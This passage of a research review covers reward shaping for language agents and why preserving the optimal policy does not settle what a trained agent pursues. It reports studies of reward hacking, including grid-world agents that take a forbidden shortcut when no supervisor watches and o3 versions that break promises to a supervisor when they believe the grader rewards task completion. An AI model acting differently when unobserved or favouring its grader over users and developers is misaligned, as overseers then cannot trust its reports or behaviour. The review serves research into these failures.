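|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| Outcome with potential-based shaping | 87.9% | 8.8% |
| Immediate progress | 11.4% | 86.5% |

The final shaped agent behaved almost exactly like the one trained on the outcome, while the agent trained on the progress score learned a different policy. All three agents trained for 100,000 updates, and the comparison covers only the final networks, so it does not show whether shaping made learning faster.

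A further test used the progress score as the only reward and varied the discount factor. The score was the change in confidence minus costs, with no discount factor inside it. With a discount factor of 0, where later progress did not count, the network agreed with the best policy in 6.9% of the situations. Agreement rose to 49.0% at 0.7 and 87.8% at 0.95. At a discount factor of 1, the changes in confidence add up to the final chance of being right minus the initial one, so the progress score can safely replace the outcome, but only because the verifier in this test computed exact probabilities.

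Wu and colleagues saw the same contrast between outcome and progress rewards when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on versions of the task written in ordinary language. They tested the potential-based reward only on the small network and caution that the result does not establish robustness to learned verifiers.

### Judges and implicit rewards

Turn-level feedback often comes from another language model that reads the conversation. This judge can supply a potential, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with milestones, or divide up the outcome reward. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* describes a judge that gives each turn a weight, which sets the turn's share of the outcome reward. If the weights add up to 1 and there is no discounting, every conversation keeps the same total reward, so the best policies stay the same.

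A learning algorithm can still go wrong if it credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onward. This is normally safe because an action cannot change earlier rewards, but here the judge sets all the weights after reading the whole conversation, so a later response can change the rewards for earlier turns. Suppose that on the last turn response X succeeds 80% of the time and response Y 60%. If the judge attributes 30% of the success to the last turn after X and 90% after Y, that turn earns 0.24 on average after X and 0.54 after Y. The agent then learns to prefer Y, even though X succeeds more often.

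*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization* itself uses no judge. It builds its turn rewards from the token rewards that PRIME uses. Individual token rewards are often noisy over many turns, according to the paper. Combining them by turn can reduce the noise, but it does not make them potential-based, so adding them to the outcome reward can still change which policy is optimal, as with PRIME.

### Advice that only the teacher sees

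Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, use the model being trained as its own teacher. The agent first attempts the task without help. The same model then receives written advice for that kind of task and computes the probability of each token in the attempt given that advice. Tokens more probable than the average for their turn get a positive reward, and the others get a negative one. A further factor strengthens these rewards when the attempts that are most probable given the advice also tend to earn higher returns. After training, the agent works without the advice.

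The rewards within each turn add up to zero, so they do not change the total for the attempt. Like any numbers that add up to zero, they can be written as changes in a potential that starts and ends at zero. Zhang and colleagues state that policy invariance would require a fixed potential that depends only on the state. Theirs depends on tokens the agent has yet to write. For example, if a turn has three tokens with log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3, the average is −2 and the rewards before rescaling are 1, 0 and −1. If the last log-probability were −6, the average would be −3 and the first token's reward would be 2 instead of 1.

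The method also adds the rescaled token signal directly to the advantage. As with step scores in mathematics, this bypasses the cancellation. If every attempt at a task fails, GRPO's outcome advantage is zero, but the teacher's signal still changes the model. This can help an agent that has not yet found a solution, but it can mislead the agent if the advice is wrong.

*PGPO* (2026) uses the advantage in a similar way. It estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state and turns the differences into an advantage signal. The paper notes that the classical guarantee applies to fixed potentials, but these estimates change with each group of attempts.

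### Tracing credit through the verifier

Li and colleagues' method, VICT, builds on the verifier, the program that checks the final result. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the verifier checks the product, its options and its price. VICT separates the verifier's checks and uses logs to find which actions affected each one. It then works out which checks mattered for success or failure and adds a limited correction to the advantage of the actions linked to them. If an agent chooses the right size and colour but buys the wrong shirt, the outcome reward treats the whole attempt as a failure, while VICT can credit the choice of options and penalise the purchase.

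VICT makes no correction when the evidence is missing or ambiguous, and it keeps the original outcome reward. The corrections can still change what the agent learns, and Li and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee policy invariance. Their proof shows only that every corrected action has a recorded link to a relevant check, not that the action caused the success.

The table compares both methods with GRPO using only the outcome reward, giving success rates in percent. ALFWorld is the set of household tasks that Zhao and colleagues also used.

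| Method and model | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with method | WebShop, outcome only | WebShop, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distilled shaping, Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0 | 94.5 | 63.3 | 76.6 |
| Self-distilled shaping, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2 | 96.1 | 72.6 | 79.7 |
| VICT, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 | 91.0 | 56.8 | 81.7 |
| VICT, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 93.7 | 66.1 | 83.6 |

These gains are much larger than those from step scores in mathematics, but part of the advantage is faster learning. After 150 training steps, self-distilled shaping led GRPO by 19.5 points on ALFWorld with the 3-billion-parameter model. After 300 steps, the lead had roughly halved, with GRPO at 86.7% and a version of the shaping method at 96.1%. The method helped less reliably with search questions. Most of its average gain there with the same model came from one of seven datasets, where accuracy rose from 26.4% to 64.9%.

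Li and colleagues ran controls that help explain VICT's gain. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.6% on ALFWorld and 78.2% on WebShop when the verifier's checks were rewarded directly, without tracing, which is about two thirds of the full improvement. It scored only 79.4% and 67.3% when the same number of corrections were assigned to random actions. Most of the gain therefore comes from the information in the checks, and the rest comes from linking it to the right actions. Preparing the verifiers took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work per domain.

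Outcome-only training can also improve a great deal without feedback on individual turns. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the randomness of an agent's choices can fluctuate wildly during training with sparse rewards. It added terms to the training objective that encourage randomness but keep it close to its past average. This raised GRPO's average success on ALFWorld from 63.3% to 75.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model. On ScienceWorld's text-based science experiments, it raised PPO's average success from 38.4% to 96.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model. A weak result from outcome rewards may therefore reflect unstable training rather than missing information about individual turns.

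### Is there a distance to completion?

A Lyapunov function for a language agent would measure how far the task is from completion. If some action could always lower it by at least a fixed amount, an agent restricted to such actions would be certain to finish. Perkins and Barto's proof assumes a known goal, a measurable state, and that some available action always makes progress.

Tasks with a programmed verifier come closest to meeting these conditions. VICT found about six checks per task on average in both ALFWorld and WebShop. The number of unmet checks is zero when the task is complete and positive otherwise, as a Lyapunov function requires. But often no action available to the agent lowers this number. To heat an egg and put it on the counter, the agent first has to find the egg, and opening an empty cupboard meets no check. Repairing a program may require changes that make more tests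 fail before they all pass, just as the pendulum sometimes has to lose energy to reach the top sooner.

The weaker condition for random systems can sometimes replace a guaranteed decrease. If the egg is equally likely to be in any of ten unopened cupboards, opening one has at least a 10% chance of success, and an agent that opens them one by one will find it. Even the weaker condition fails after an irreversible mistake. Once an agent has bought the wrong shirt and the attempt has ended, no action can bring it closer to the goal.

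When the task is to gather information, an agent's uncertainty is a natural measure of its distance from the goal, but useful evidence can increase that uncertainty. In the example with two possible answers, a test result favouring B lowers the probability of the leading answer from 80% to 57%. This makes the agent less sure, even though the result may be the first step towards correcting a mistake.

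Open-ended tasks lack a known target. No program can determine when a report is as useful as possible, and a judge may give a high score only because it is lenient. Zhang treats such scores as proxies until someone has checked them against what happens when the agent continues from the scored step or acts differently. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined in detail, 32 include a mechanism for handling the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps.

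One could define the distance as the expected number of turns a successful policy still needs. If the policy is certain to finish, this number falls by one per turn on average. But computing it requires such a policy, which is what training is supposed to find, and a learned estimate is not guaranteed to fall.

An imperfect distance can still serve as a potential, because policy invariance does not require the distance to fall. Many language agents train without discounting. In that case, Lyapunov shaping and potential-based shaping differ only in how they treat the end of an attempt, but this difference can change which policy is best. Suppose a task has six checks and gives a reward of 1 for meeting all of them. One plan meets all six 20% of the time and none otherwise, while another always meets exactly five. If the final distance is the share of unmet checks and the program subtracts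 it from the reward, the first plan earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average and the second earns 0 − 1/6 ≈ −0.17, so the agent prefers a plan that never completes the task. Setting the final distance to zero restores the original order, 0.2 against 0, but also removes the credit for coming close.

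## Why an unchanged optimum does not fix what a trained agent pursues

Suppose a designer adds a potential-based reward correctly, with the right discount factor and a final potential of zero. The optimal policies are then the same as before, so it is tempting to conclude that the trained agent will pursue the same thing as it would have without the extra reward. That conclusion needs three more assumptions:

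- Training reaches an optimal policy.
- All optimal policies act alike in situations that did not come up in training.
- The agent's behaviour reveals what it pursues.

Here, an agent pursues a coin if it still heads for the coin when the coin is somewhere new. This describes what the agent would do, so it doesn't require the agent to have thoughts or wishes.

### Training that stops at a shortcut

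In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options and a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Following the suggestion was an easy way to earn part of the reward, since the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The best policy was to do the arithmetic, which would always earn the reward.

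After 100 updates, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test on 512 questions. The reward already had the intended optimum, but the models learned something else, so preserving that optimum would not have prevented this. Training can also depend on details that don't affect the optimum, such as the constant that Müller and Kudenko added to their potentials.

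### Two optimal agents that part ways

More than one policy can be optimal, and an agent that reaches an optimum may have learned any of them. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor, and during training a coin worth 1 always lies at the right-hand end. One agent has learned to go to the coin, and another has learned to go right. Both collect the coin on their second move, for a return of 0.9 with γ = 0.9, and no policy does better. A potential of 0.5 in the starting cell lowers both returns to 0.4. If someone moves the coin to the left-hand end after training, the first agent goes left to the coin and the second still goes right.

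| Policy | Training, task reward | Training, with the potential | Coin on the left, task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Go right | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

The two agents make the same moves in every training attempt, so any reward based on states and actions gives them the same total. This includes potential-based rewards, plain bonuses and even a flawless score for every step. To separate the agents, the designer has to change the training situations, for example by sometimes placing the coin on the left so that always going right is no longer optimal.

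In 2022, two groups of researchers, led by Langosco and Shah, described this kind of failure as goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the designer rewarded. In the best-known experiment, an agent was trained on video game levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since studied the problem on a larger scale, with more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar test environments. They identify salient features as one cause of the agents' behavior in those environments.

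### The same behaviour for different reasons

An observer who sees only good behaviour may still misjudge what an agent pursues. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, placed language models in small text-based grid worlds. One of these tests whether an agent tries to avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum for safety, but its written reasoning showed that it walked onto the tile because it had mistaken it for an object to collect. It would presumably have behaved differently if it had understood the tile.

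A harder case is a model that behaves well because it expects a high score for doing so. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's output. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts the same way as one that follows the developers' wishes.

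More varied training remedies the agent that goes right, but it may not work against reward-seeking. Placing the coin on the left exposes the agent that goes right, because going right then earns nothing. But a model that correctly anticipates its grader still earns a high reward in each new training situation.

Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task they could complete only by using it. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's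 o3 model, both from a capabilities training run with no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but its honesty depended heavily on that belief.

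They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four versions of o3, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of these other authorities, the models' preferences changed much less. This suggests that training specifically increased the grader's influence, rather than just making the models more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

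Models often failed to recall the invented facts in some tests, and an unnoticed difference between the documents could bias the results towards one authority. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, the user and the leadership respectively. It usually identified the right authority, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

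The effect may also be specific to certain training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

The o3 result means that a model trained with dense rewards can pay increasing attention to the grader even if those rewards preserve the optimum. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, following the grader and following the developers are both optimal, and potential-based shaping keeps both optimal. Step scores could conceivably increase attention to the grader by giving the model more judgments to anticipate. The o3 experiments did not test this, because they compared stages of one run rather than different kinds of reward.

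### Which traits training spreads

If several policies are optimal, something other than the optimum must determine which one training produces. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the outcome depends on how strongly training reinforces each way of thinking because of the behaviour it produces, and on how likely that way of thinking was to begin with.

Soubki and colleagues give an exact formula for the first part. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the score of a given answer stays fixed, then

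change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to become more likely. It is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under natural selection.

Suppose half of a model's answers follow a suggestion. Of these, 90% are correct, compared with 30% of the others. An update makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong one 15% less likely, so the probabilities still add up to 1. The share of answers that follow the suggestion then rises from 50% to 53.75%, although the reward depends only on correctness. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, estimates based on the formula closely matched the measured rise in suggestion-following.

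The formula also helps to compare dense rewards. In a plain policy gradient, a potential acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. For small updates, it therefore leaves the average pressure on every trait unchanged, including unwanted ones. A plain bonus for each step adds a new pressure, so any habit that tends to raise the step scores will spread, as lines like "Step ready" did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

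Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. The team checked the framework on several training pipelines and models, and wants such measurements to give researchers a shared way to test arguments about why a trait spreads.

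One such argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, explains how this could happen. If 10,000 training attempts are split evenly across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 attempts of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10 attempts. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, can improve in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail even if it was rare at first, provided that it helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the local tricks do.

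In the toy model, every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and getting better at one approach does not help with the other. The model's author calls some of these assumptions unrealistic. A reader objected that arithmetic generalises well without being reward-seeking, so variety should favour useful general skills too. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that do as well as possible in training.

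Potential-based shaping changes the total reward of every strategy from a given start by the same amount, so it does not change the advantage of a general strategy. A separate learned scorer in each environment might increase that advantage, because a model that anticipates scorers could use that skill more often. This remains a conjecture, because neither Højmark's nor van der Weij's team set out to compare sparse rewards with dense ones, or plain bonuses with potential-based ones.

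### Whether safe shaping can tip the balance

Potential-based shaping can plausibly still affect what an agent comes to pursue. An agent learns only from what it tries, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which policies and motives are ever evaluated against the reward. A potential can change exploration because, for an agent that learns action values, it acts as a starting guess at those values.

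An early lead can then grow. Suppose a model uses strategy A 60% of the time and strategy B 20% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, and in the remaining 20% of attempts it fails and earns nothing. The average reward is 0.8. If the model turns a score for each strategy into a probability with the usual exponential rule, an average policy-gradient update changes each score in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

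This gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B. A's score rises three times as fast, although both earn the same amount. If early guidance had swapped their shares, B would have pulled ahead. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which studies how a model's starting point affects training, describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

Shaping may also influence an agent through the way its neural network generalizes. A network that learns action values from shaped rewards has to fit Q − Φ instead of Q. The two functions rank the actions in each state identically, but a network that learns Q − Φ imperfectly may behave differently in unfamiliar states from one that learns Q imperfectly. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, simulated humanoids trained with potentials ran with a different gait from those trained without them, although the two groups learned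 at nearly the same speed.

However, a potential gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer A to B. The shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) for both, so once the agent's estimates are accurate, the two strategies are as evenly matched as before. Even if the designer wants A because it will behave better after training, the reward does not stop later updates from moving the agent towards B.

For many language models, even the temporary influence is small or absent. With GRPO and a single total reward per attempt, the potential cancels before the update, so it can't affect what the model tries next. With a plain policy gradient, the potential changes only the noise in the updates. That noise can determine which of two tied strategies gets ahead, but a designer can't rely on it to produce the right one.

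Potential-based shaping can therefore matter most for agents that learn action values and explore from scratch. Its influence on them depends on the potential, the learning algorithm and chance. A designer who wants an agent to reliably prefer one of two optimal strategies has to change the objective or the training situations.

### When the outcome reward is wrong

Faster or better-directed learning helps only if the reward favours what the designer wants. Many of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds let researchers check this, because they have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer intended.

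In one of them, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that the agent should avoid. The observed reward includes a penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes the penalty. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40, close to the estimated maximum, but a hidden reward of only about 25. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap.

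They then tried several remedies on this task:

- A method called GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state, which gives credit to individual steps. The outcome did not change.
- A prompt told the model to consider unexplored regions and to question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, then found the shortcut and settled on it.
- A longer record of past moves, 10 steps instead of 2, made no difference.
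- A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the shortcut, and one ten times as large made the model's output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao describe the problem mainly as a failure to explore, because the model settles on the shortcut before it discovers the safe route. But when the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more observed reward, so an agent that had explored both routes thoroughly would still choose it. The prompt experiment fits this explanation, since the extra exploration only delayed the result.

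Potential-based shaping would not help either, because it would lower the totals of both routes equally and leave the shortcut ahead.

Boat Race is less clear-cut. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, they earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible observed reward is about 50, which would make stepping back and forth a poor policy under either measure. But in a separate test without training, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned an observed reward of only 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The observed reward may therefore be nearly the same for both behaviors, in which case better exploration would give the agent little reason to switch.

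In a third world, Island Navigation, the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The smaller models still failed, apparently because they mistook water for the goal. Entering water ends the attempt, which loses less reward than wandering at −1 per step. GiGPO did not fix this, although one training run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal reliably. Here the optimum is the intended one, so a good potential could guide the agent towards it, but the researchers did not test one.

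Policy invariance thus preserves whatever the outcome reward favours, good or bad. Even rewards that a program can check may favour bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a check of the final answer ignores how the model got there, although people often assume that such rewards are hard to exploit. The check can encourage a model to guess or make up its reasoning. As with step scores in mathematics, potential-based rewards for intermediate steps would not correct this.
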